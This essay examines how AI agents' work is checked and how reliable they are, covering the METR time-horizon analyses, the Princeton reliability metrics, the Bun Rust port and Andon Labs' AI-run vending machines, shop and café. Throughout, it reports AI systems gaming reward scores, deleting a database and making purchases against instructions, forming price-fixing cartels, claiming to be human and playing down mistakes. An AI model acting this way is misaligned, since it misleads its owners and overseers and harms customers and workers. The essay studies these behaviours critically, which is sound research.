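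Jiang and colleagues saw an extreme case when they simplified their keyword score to count only the share of keywords that appeared, without comparing their order or number. The model began writing very long answers, which were more likely to contain the keywords, and its average open-ended score fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

Learned reward models have milder forms of the same problem. Yin and colleagues trained one version on a mixture of mathematics and chat. The AlpacaEval judge preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 68.1% of the time, or 54.0% after the benchmark's adjustment for length. Some of the longer answers may well have been more useful, so the difference doesn't measure gaming alone.

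When Yin and colleagues replaced the judge in their tests with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had played no part in the training, the AlpacaEval score for chat practice fell from 61.2 to 21.9, and the score for mathematics practice fell from 29.9 to 8.9. The size of the scores therefore depends on the choice of judge, but chat practice still came out well ahead, so its advantage is unlikely to be a quirk of one judge.

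An agent trained to run a shop might be rewarded when the owner approves of its weekly report. Writing a more reassuring report is much easier than raising sales, and the owner might not notice that sales hadn't risen until the accounts came in. A second owner reading the same reports wouldn't help much.

### Changing the work so that it can be checked

Developers can also restructure the work without changing the judge. *Rethinking Verifiability*, a blog post on checking AI's work, points out that a problem with only a weak check may contain smaller problems with stronger ones, and suggests that an agent could create such checks as it works. If a client gives only a written description of a program, the agent can write tests from the description and then search for code that passes them. This helps only if the tests reflect what the client wants, and the audits of coding benchmarks show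 that expert-written tests often don't.

The best-known success of this approach is the port of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 11 days in May 2026. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had an interest in presenting the project as a success.

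Sumner wanted to move to Rust because Bun kept having memory bugs, such as using memory after releasing it. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, rejects many of these mistakes.

He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, then had it try three files. An early attempt at all 1,448 files went wrong within minutes because copies of Claude interfered with one another's work. After he changed the instructions, 64 copies worked in parallel, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at the peak. At least two other copies reviewed each change. They saw only the code, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

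When this stage ended, none of the new code worked. Claude then fixed the compile errors, got individual commands running, and worked through Bun's test suite, aiming to pass every test. The suite makes about a million checks. It is written in TypeScript, not Zig, so it could test the new version exactly as it had tested the old one.

The test suite therefore had little to do with writing the first draft, but it defined what a finished port had to do. Sumner hadn't expected the experiment to work, but decided to go ahead when a large share of the tests began to pass and he saw how closely the new code matched the original.

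The tests weren't enough on their own. Bun's developers ran them on every change to the Zig version, and memory bugs still got through. The compiler helped, but the first Rust version contained code marked "unsafe", where Rust's usual guarantees don't fully apply. The AI reviewers caught some bugs that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have released the same memory twice. Sumner also monitored the work and changed the process when it produced bad code.

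According to Sumner, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used the new version since 17 June, and hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that the developers hadn't yet released, which supports part of that account.

*The Pragmatic Engineer*'s "What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?" describes how a nine-month estimate for a rewrite often turns into 18 months or more, because people keep adding features to the old program and the new one has to catch up. Bun's rewrite took 11 days, which left much less time for that to happen.

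The Bun port shows that AI can do a very large job when somebody has already specified the result. Bun's developers had spent five years deciding what it should do, and Claude only had to reproduce those decisions, which were recorded in the old program and its tests. Some office work is similar, such as moving a payroll to new software and checking that everyone's pay comes out the same. Running a shop is different, because a new shop has no earlier version to match and an established one would be run poorly if it just copied last year's decisions.

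### Whether strategy has usable checks too

Ozzie Gooen, who develops software for decision analysis, thinks people exaggerate how hard it is to check strategic work. In *6 Potential Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, he argues that AI could soon become good at questions such as which companies should replace their chief executives. He rejects the common view that AI improves only at tasks that are easy to verify, citing coding, where models have become better at writing clear documentation and maintainable code even though no test fully measures either.

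Gooen also lists checks that would work for strategy. Developers could test whether a model predicts what particular experts would conclude after careful thought, measure how well it plays complex strategy games such as Civilization 5, or score its forecasts against what happens. Weaker checks include looking for contradictions in its arguments and comparing its answers with those of larger models. He adds that human strategists face the same lack of feedback, and that people trust many of them without much of a track record.

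Gooen's point about coding is only partly convincing. METR's maintainers rejected much of the AI code that passed its tests, often over the qualities he mentions. Still, models have some skill at these things, so not all progress can require an exact checker.

The best objection to his list is that each check measures only something close to strategy. A model that predicts experts' conclusions will also reproduce their mistakes. A strategy game has fixed rules and can be restarted, so skill at it may not carry over to strategy outside games. Forecasting is his strongest example, because forecasts can be checked against what happens and a model can be tested on thousands of questions. But a manager needs to know what would happen under each of several choices, and will see the result of only one. An agent might predict next week's candle sales very accurately at the current price without knowing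 what would happen if it doubled the price.

A shop can test some choices by trying different prices in different weeks, but it can't compare the results of hiring and not hiring the same person. Gooen's checks are therefore a good argument for AI that gives strategic advice, especially when a person makes the final decision, but a weaker one for putting AI in charge.

Gooen's claim is narrower. In replies to comments, he says it would be fine for such systems to be slow and fairly expensive, and he expects much of the benefit of better strategy to come from training on specific tasks anyway. He thinks building a large piece of software depends less on great strategy than on narrower abilities, such as keeping a lot of information in memory. The same may be true of running a shop. When the manager in San Francisco lost track of its own attendance policy, the problem was memory. Developers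 can test for that with a simulated shop and a program that checks whether the agent still follows the rules it wrote.

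## Why an agent that can do a task may not do it reliably

A theorem prover can fail many times before it finds a correct proof, because the proof checker Lean rejects the failures, but an agent's wrong refunds and orders take effect along with the right ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database against its instructions, and that OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. Internal tests had suggested that both agents were capable.

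### Thirty good days in a row

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through a day without a serious mistake, and the days are independent. Its chance of getting through 30 days in a row is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At 99% a day, the chance is 74%. To have a 90% chance of getting through all 30 days, the agent must make serious mistakes on no more than about one day in 285 on average.

An agent's failures on different days aren't independent. If it always misreads one supplier's invoices, its failures will cluster around that supplier's deliveries, and months without a delivery may be clean. One mistake can also cause another, as when a wrong stock count on Monday leads to a wrong order on Tuesday. If the agent noticed and repaired half of its mistakes before they did damage, it would have 95% good days instead of 90%, and its chance of a clean month would rise from 4% to 21%.

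### A half-life for agents

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate. The length is the time a human expert needs, however fast the agent works. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for how success depends on length. The agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, then:

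chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggests this could happen if a long task is a chain of smaller ones that all have to go right, and the agent is bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The rule also gives the horizon for any other success rate. Setting 2^(−t/h) equal to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon. For 99%, t = 0.0145h, so an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about seven minutes.

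### The measured 80% horizons are shorter

The table compares METR's estimates with the rule's prediction of 0.32h at 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) collects the GPT-5 figures. METR tested the first three models on its older set of tasks and Claude Mythos Preview on a revised set.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
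| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 09 min | 3 h 06 min |

All four 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's rule predicts. The rule puts the 50% horizon at about three times the 80% horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, and for Opus 4.5 the ratio is almost eleven.

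Some of this is noise. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and at the low end Ord's rule predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the measured 27 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the later Claude Opus 4.6. Horizons of a few minutes are also uncertain because a slight improvement can move an agent's horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of those two lengths are almost equally hard for AI. But noise alone should push some estimates above the prediction, and these estimates are all below it.

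A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same shortfall. Suppose that, at every length, half of the tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard, with half-lives of 20 hours and one hour. Ord's rule holds exactly for each kind. The agent's 50% horizon for the whole collection is 3 hours 14 minutes, from which the rule would predict an 80% horizon of just over an hour, but the actual figure is 41 minutes. The hard tasks cause failures even when they are short, and the easy ones keep the overall success rate up when they are long. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote.

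OpenAI's research work seems to follow this pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If the agents failed at a constant rate over the length of a task, they would complete about 21% of tasks twice as long, but they completed 35%. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do on a particular job, even when the job's length is known.

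### Whether agents get steadier as a task goes on

Another explanation is that an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a formula that has one more parameter, k:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's rule. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first few minutes becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton found values of k between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. He suggests that people who understand a task well enough to get started rarely fail later, while AI models make random errors throughout.

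This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he puts the typical k for AI at about 0.6. For a given 50% horizon, a lower k makes short tasks less reliable. With k at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 drops from 93 minutes to 44, closer to METR's 27. The 99% horizon drops from about four minutes to 15 seconds.

The 15-second figure is only a rough estimate because it depends heavily on which curve is fitted to the data. Hamilton found that METR's usual curve fits about as well as his own, and Ord says METR's gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer. The two curves are nearly the same except where there is little data.

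Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that a k below 1 doesn't establish a falling failure rate, because it could also come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, and a curve of success against length can't distinguish the two. To separate them, Zhao runs the same task more than once. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of succeeding in both of two runs is 2^(−t/h) squared, which equals the chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long. This is true of both easy and hard tasks, so it is also true of a mixture, provided that the mixture is the same at every length. Requiring two successes should then halve the 50% horizon, and requiring four should cut it to a quarter. If the failure rate fell during a task, the horizon would shrink by more than this.

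In METR's data, requiring repeated success shortens the time horizon less. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon for four successes out of four was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one. Zhao's own analysis found no sign that any model's failure rate falls during a task. For the five strongest models in the older data, it suggested that either the failure rate rises during a task or the difficulty of tasks for AI grows faster than the time people need to do them. The newer data are less clear, because this result disappears when Zhao counts only tasks that METR timed with real people. The method also assumes that repeated runs don't fail together for an outside reason, such as a faulty server.

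Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs on METR's tasks were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent. So a model with a 50% success rate mostly succeeds consistently on some tasks and fails consistently on others. An owner could avoid giving the agent the tasks it fails, if there were a way to recognise them in advance.

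### Measuring reliability directly

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where an average success rate is not enough to get a system approved. They divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics | An agent scores well if |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, kinds of action, order of actions, resources used | Repeated runs of a task go the same way |
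| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Its accuracy holds up when conditions change |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Its stated confidence shows when it will fail |
| Safety | Compliance, severity of harm | It seldom breaks rules, and does little damage when it does |

Outcome consistency shows how this differs from accuracy. If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, the task's score is:

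(2p − 1)²

The agent's consistency score is the average over all tasks. With five runs per task, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. A task also scores 1 if the agent fails all five runs, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. An agent that solves every task four times out of five is 80% accurate and scores 0.36. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest is also 80% accurate, but it scores 1.

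The researchers measure prompt robustness by dividing the agent's accuracy on reworded instructions by its accuracy on the originals, and they cap the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when customers write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" scores 0.75.

Measuring predictability takes more than one number because an agent's confidence can match its average success rate without helping to predict whether it will succeed on a particular task. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. Discrimination measures how often, across all pairs of one success and one failure, the agent was more confident about the success. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and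 result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study predates GPT-6 Astra. The models worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent talks to customers and changes their bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

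Each model tried each task five times. The team turned off the random choice of words where possible, but runs still differed because small rounding errors and changes in server load can alter a model's output. The team also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of every instruction, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed the names and formats of the data. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and an AI judge checked whether it had broken any rules.

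Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over those two years. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a problem and so vary more between runs.

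The models coped well with broken tools, but many were still sensitive to the wording of a request. Handling varied wording matters more for a support desk, because tools fail only occasionally but every customer words things differently. Recent models judged their overall chance of success better and broke fewer rules, but on GAIA they were no better at recognising which of their answers were wrong. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters.

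The team used only 26 airline tasks and tried only one set of agent software on each benchmark. Better software might add checks that catch some of these failures. The choice of what to average is also debatable. An owner who cares only about the final booking may not mind if the agent looks up the flight first one day and the passenger first the next, but this difference lowers the agent's consistency score.

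IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took a different test and answered 62.5% of its questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%, depending on how often it answered the other questions correctly. If the average were 92.5%, a buyer who saw only that figure would think the model far more dependable than it is, because it would still get more than a third of the questions wrong once in five attempts.

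### Whether reliability simply arrives later

Reliability may follow capability after a delay. If the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same pace, AI will go from doing a task half the time to doing it 80% of the time in a fixed number of months. Ord calculated the delays by assuming a constant failure rate and the seven-month doubling time that METR had found by early 2025. On those assumptions, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would reach it about four years after. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would shorten the delays to between six and seven months for 80% and about two years for 99%.

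METR's figures support this view at 80% reliability. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the length of task that agents complete with 50% reliability (the 50% horizon) doubled every 207 days, and the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that every variation of the analysis changed the doubling times by less than 10%, though the horizons could be off by a factor of two.

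The actual waits have been a little longer than Ord's rule predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour in early 2025. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was still under half an hour at the end of that year, but Mythos Preview's was over three hours by May 2026. So the 80% horizon took between nine and fifteen months to reach an hour. GPT-5 reached a 50% horizon of about three hours in August 2025, by Lee's figures, and Mythos Preview matched that at 80% within about nine months.

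None of this shows how long agents will take to reach 99% reliability. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliable performance, and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. METR acknowledges in its original paper that it had too few tasks to measure 95% success with confidence. Even an agent that never failed would have to complete about 300 tasks before a tester could be 95% sure that its success rate was above 99%, and METR's revised suite has only 228 tasks of all lengths. The two curves also differ twentyfold at 99%, which is about 17 months of progress at the four-month doubling pace.

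The Princeton results are harder to explain as a simple delay, because reliability on GAIA barely moved while accuracy climbed. Consistency may have stayed flat because models kept starting to solve new tasks that they hadn't yet mastered. When a model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, and it recovers only as the model gets close to solving the task every time. If this explains the flat trend, consistency should be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues looked for that dip across GAIA's three levels and generally didn't find it, since consistency usually rose or fell steadily with difficulty.

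The parts of reliability have also improved at different speeds, which a single delay wouldn't explain. Calibration and rule-following got noticeably better, while consistency and agents' ability to spot their own errors did not. The Princeton team thinks developers may have trained for the first two on purpose. If so, developers can improve reliability by working on it, but owners can't count on the next model being more reliable unless its developers have done that work.

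Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon for real research tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. By OpenAI's figures, the success rate on those tasks that take four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, a large gain but still far below 80%.

METR has since published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). According to Newsroom America, they include much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where the work called for judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The delay between a 50% success rate and higher rates, when estimated from software tasks, may not apply to work like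 that, where AI hasn't yet reached 50%.

Most of METR's tasks also let an agent recover from mistakes. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones, including that very few are "punishing". An agent that writes a bad line of code can usually run the program, see the error and fix it before anyone grades the result, but it can't reverse a payment so easily.

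## AI agents in charge of real shops

The most direct tests of open-ended work come from Andon Labs, which gives AI agents small businesses to run. Anthropic worked with it on an early test. The tests began with a simulated vending machine, moved on to real machines in offices, and by 2026 included a shop and a café with human staff.

### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson, co-founders of Andon Labs, tested how well AI agents run a simulated vending machine. The agent has to keep the machine stocked, order from suppliers, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each task is easy, but it is hard to keep doing them sensibly because a single run takes more than 20 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Results varied a great deal between runs.

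Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, two strong models of early 2025, made a profit in most runs. But according to Steel.dev, a site that catalogues agent benchmarks, every model failed in some runs. An agent would misread a delivery schedule, forget an order, or enter a "meltdown", a loop of irrelevant activity from which it rarely recovered.

The agents more likely broke down because they failed to look things up, or reasoned badly about what they found, than because they ran out of space in their context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. There was no clear link between breakdowns and a full window, and the agents could also store notes outside it.

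The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers who act against the agent's interests. A model's score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the year.

No model has come near the $63,000 estimate. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported a test in which three models ran rival machines. The best, Claude Opus 5, finished with an average of $11,182, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the estimate assumes no rivals. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, and they began coordinating prices once they learned that they would compete on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to the aggregator Distill Intelligence,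 Claude Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs and still did poorly. Price-fixing is illegal in most countries, so a higher balance in this test can reflect worse conduct.

### Project Vend

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a month. They told the agent, which they named Claudius, to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, according to the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat app. People did the physical work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that, for its vending machines in general, the company restocks the shelves for a fee when an agent asks.

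Claudius lost money. Anthropic credited it with quickly finding suppliers of unusual goods, but concluded that "we would not hire Claudius". Employees talked it into giving discounts and stocking tungsten cubes, a novelty item that it sold at a loss. It also made up an account on the payment app Venmo, according to the news site Particle News. On 1 April it insisted that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer, and sent the security staff a stream of panicked messages.

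These customers worked for an AI company, so they were more likely than most shoppers to test what an AI would agree to. Even so, a competent shopkeeper could have dealt with them without protection.

For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave it access to customer records and its own stock levels. AllMind's *Project Vend* lists two more agents, a chief executive named Seymour Cash and a merchandise maker named Clothius. The business expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks became rare.

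It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from better models, because the tools and procedures changed at the same time. The Decoder credits better software and more bureaucracy, and adds that the agent could still be manipulated and still made legal errors. The business also stayed small. At one point it had taken in $2,649.20, about 18% of its $15,000 third-quarter target.

Claudius did much worse in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, where Andon Labs and Anthropic installed another machine. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the reporters persuaded it to start a kind of socialist revolution and give away snacks and a PlayStation 5. It also ordered a live fish, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. The machine had lost more than $1,000 by the end of the trial, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by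 AI*. A newsroom looking for a story is a harsh test, and the losses don't show how Claudius would have done with ordinary customers. But a shop that is open to the public can't choose its customers, and a few determined ones can do a lot of damage if the agent gives in to them.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Market opened on 10 April 2026 on Union Street in San Francisco, on an expensive stretch of boutiques and yoga studios. Its manager, an AI agent called Luna, initially ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and started with a budget of $100,000. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), Luna controls the bank account, email, bookkeeping, security cameras, purchasing, prices and staff rota, among other things.

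Luna posted its job advertisements within five minutes, according to Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026). About a hundred people applied. It interviewed 20 of them in video calls of 5 to 15 minutes and did most of the talking. According to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), it hired two shop workers at $22 to $24 an hour, without health insurance. Luna also found painters, commissioned a mural, and filled the shelves with books, games, granola bars and many candles.

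Luna made scheduling mistakes almost at once, though accounts of them differ. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* says Luna forgot to arrange staff for the opening. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* gives a milder account, in which Luna scheduled too few people for the busy weekend and changed its decision after a discussion with the team. ABC7 New York's *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* describes three days with nobody on the rota, which may be the same mistake. Spider's Web adds that scheduling errors closed the shop for several days.

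Andon Labs opened its Stockholm café in mid-April under another agent, Mona. In these businesses, a lead agent acts as chief executive and delegates purchasing, customer messages and logistics to other agents (Fortune, 2026). When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

Mona had more trouble with Swedish paperwork than with hiring. Many suppliers ask customers to identify themselves with BankID, a digital identity that an AI can't hold. Mona signed a three-year, fixed-price electricity contract with Vattenfall because it didn't require BankID, and didn't look for the cheapest offer. A human newcomer could have got a BankID and compared prices, which Mona couldn't have done even with a better model. The café's sales had reached 44,000 kronor (roughly $5,000) when Distill Intelligence summarised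 them, and Mona had lost money on one event that it took on for the exposure.

#### What people still did

Petersson describes these businesses as having no human "decision-makers". That is roughly true of decisions about the candles, but people made or checked most of the decisions that could have led to legal action against the company.

Andon Labs signed the shop's lease and obtained the permits. As the staff's formal employer, it also handles their pay when Luna cancels a shift. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), a separate program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule, so that somebody can intervene over Slack. The company has had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law unless the workers themselves monitored it. Management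 logs seen by *Time* also show that one member of staff regularly had to steer Luna.

These precautions are sensible and good for the shop's workers, but they make Luna hard to evaluate. The shop's results don't reflect the mistakes that people at Andon Labs caught in time, so the shop has done better than Luna would have done alone.

### Where the agents failed, and what newer models fixed

Poor memory is one of the biggest causes of Luna's mistakes, according to Andon Labs. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, citing *Time*, reports that Luna drafted an employee handbook that then "disappeared" from its limited working memory. Luna could still find its attendance policy when somebody told it to search. The simulated vending agents of early 2025 had similar trouble with their notes. Andon Labs wrote of Vending-Bench 2 that models were getting better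 at staying coherent, at least in simulation, and now needed stronger analytical skills. But an agent in a real shop will look for a rule only if it notices that one might exist, and Luna often failed to notice.

The agents' honesty has improved unevenly. Claudius claimed to be human, and nobody has reported Luna doing the same. Luna doesn't always volunteer that it is an AI, and some applicants went through a whole interview believing they were talking to a person, but when one remarked that the camera was off, Luna replied that it had no face. Backlund told ABC7 that after the three days without staff, Luna wrote a series of messages playing down the mistake. PYMNTS reports that Luna has also made false claims about tea and the lease, and notes that its voice runs on a weaker model. The weaker model may explain some of Luna's errors on the phone, but it can't explain the cartels in the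 simulation, which models newer than Luna's original one formed in writing.

Luna resists customers' requests better than Claudius did. When a reporter for NBC News (2026) asked for a discount on a candle, Luna answered, "Sorry, no freebies, even for first-timers." One polite request is a much weaker test than a newsroom full of reporters, but the early Claudius gave in to polite requests too. PYMNTS also credits Luna with a better grasp of money.

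People at Andon Labs could still easily sway Luna's recommendations, as the dismissal of the worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts shows. After looking up its policy, Luna recommended a formal warning. The employee steering it then asked it to "think about if this is really the right fit", and Luna recommended parting ways. Petersson admitted to *Time* that the question was "leading". People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out in July, a month before they announced it. Headlines about an AI firing a human overstate Luna's role, because the employee who asked the question made much of the decision.

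Luna's own judgements of people tend to be very lenient. etailment reports 27 late arrivals without a warning, while Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, writes that Luna gave the dismissed worker progressive warnings and arranged extra training. The two accounts may cover different employees. Either way, the lateness went on for months, and Petersson thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner.

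A stronger model didn't fix this. By the time of another incident in July, Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, a far more capable model than Sonnet 4.6. An employee told Luna to expect a half-hour delay, went silent, and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna replied "no stress, get here safe" and logged the matter as "no issue". Andon Labs also replayed the dismissal with seven leading models and titled its post on the subject "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire".

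The agents' leniency may come more from their training than from a lack of ability. Developers train models to be agreeable, and The Decoder concluded from Project Vend that agents without strict guidelines tend to be too friendly and to lack business sense. Petersson says that more ruthless models made more money in his company's tests. If training is the cause, developers could probably produce a stricter manager fairly soon, though Petersson doubts that people would want to live with one. One of Luna's employees already finds it "nauseating" to work for an AI, although Luna is easygoing.

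Managers also have to judge people when they set pay. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reported a gap between the hourly wages Luna had set for women and men. With so few employees and a range of only $2 an hour, nobody can tell whether the gap reflects bias, differences in experience or chance. A human manager would have known that it might need explaining.

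The failures of physical detail are the funniest and perhaps the least important. Luna had its logo, a smiling face, printed barely larger than a pea, then couldn't reproduce the same face twice. Staff at Andon Labs had to point this out, and on some of the merchandise the face is just a circle. Luna also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and put them on sale in the shop. There are no price tags, so customers pick up a phone and ask Luna what things cost. When the NBC reporter tried to buy an unlabeled candle, Luna asked which candle it was, and the exchange stalled.

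Luna, the AI agent in charge of the shop, receives information only through cameras, messages and the phone, so it could not inspect the candle directly, as a human shop assistant would have. Adding a few barcodes would therefore help more here than using a better model.

### Why profit is a poor score

Profit seems to be the only part of running a shop that can be measured exactly, and Luna has failed to make one. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that soon after the opening Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By late April the shop had lost about $13,000. Five months after Andon Labs provided the $100,000, the bank balance was down to $61,186. Sales had come to about $20,000, and using Claude had cost about the same.

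These figures don't fit together unless the account left out some of the costs. If it began with $100,000, took in $20,000 and ended at $61,186, about $59,000 went out. Five months' rent is $37,500. Andon Market's website lists opening hours that total 56 a week, so one person on duty at $22 an hour would have cost about $22,000 over the 18 weeks from the opening to mid-August. With the bill for Claude, these costs come to nearly $80,000, not counting stock. On this estimate the shop had lost at least $60,000, although its balance fell by only $39,000. Which figure better measures Luna's performance depends on whether Luna should have to pay for its own rent, staff and computing.

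Luna's target has a similar problem. In April, Luna calculated that the shop needed to take about $500 a day to break even. Rent and one person's wages alone come to about $420 a day. If stock costs half its retail price, the shop would have to sell about $840 of goods a day to cover just those two bills. Sales have averaged roughly $130 a day.

A loss also doesn't show what caused it. *Time* partly blamed Luna's lenient management, but the lateness can't have cost much. At $130 in sales per eight-hour day, opening 91 minutes late loses about $25. Even if all 27 late arrivals had been that late, the total would be under $700. Luna's prices may have done more harm. It asked $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. But the shop might have struggled whatever it charged, since Union Street is an expensive location and plenty of new boutiques with human managers lose money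 in their first five months.

Comparing managers by profit would take many shops, because luck affects each one so much. Suppose a good manager earns $10,000 a year more than a mediocre one on average, and luck makes the profits of otherwise identical shops vary with a standard deviation of $30,000. The difference between two shops then has a standard deviation of √2 × $30,000, or about $42,400. In a contest between one shop each, the better manager would win only about 59% of the time. To give the better manager a 95% chance of the higher average profit, each would need n shops, where:

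n = (1.645 × 42,400 / 10,000)² ≈ 49

Running 98 shops for a year would cost nearly $9 million in rent. Vending-Bench can average results over five runs, but Andon Market has had only one run, and it doesn't test a single model because Andon Labs changes the model as new ones come out.

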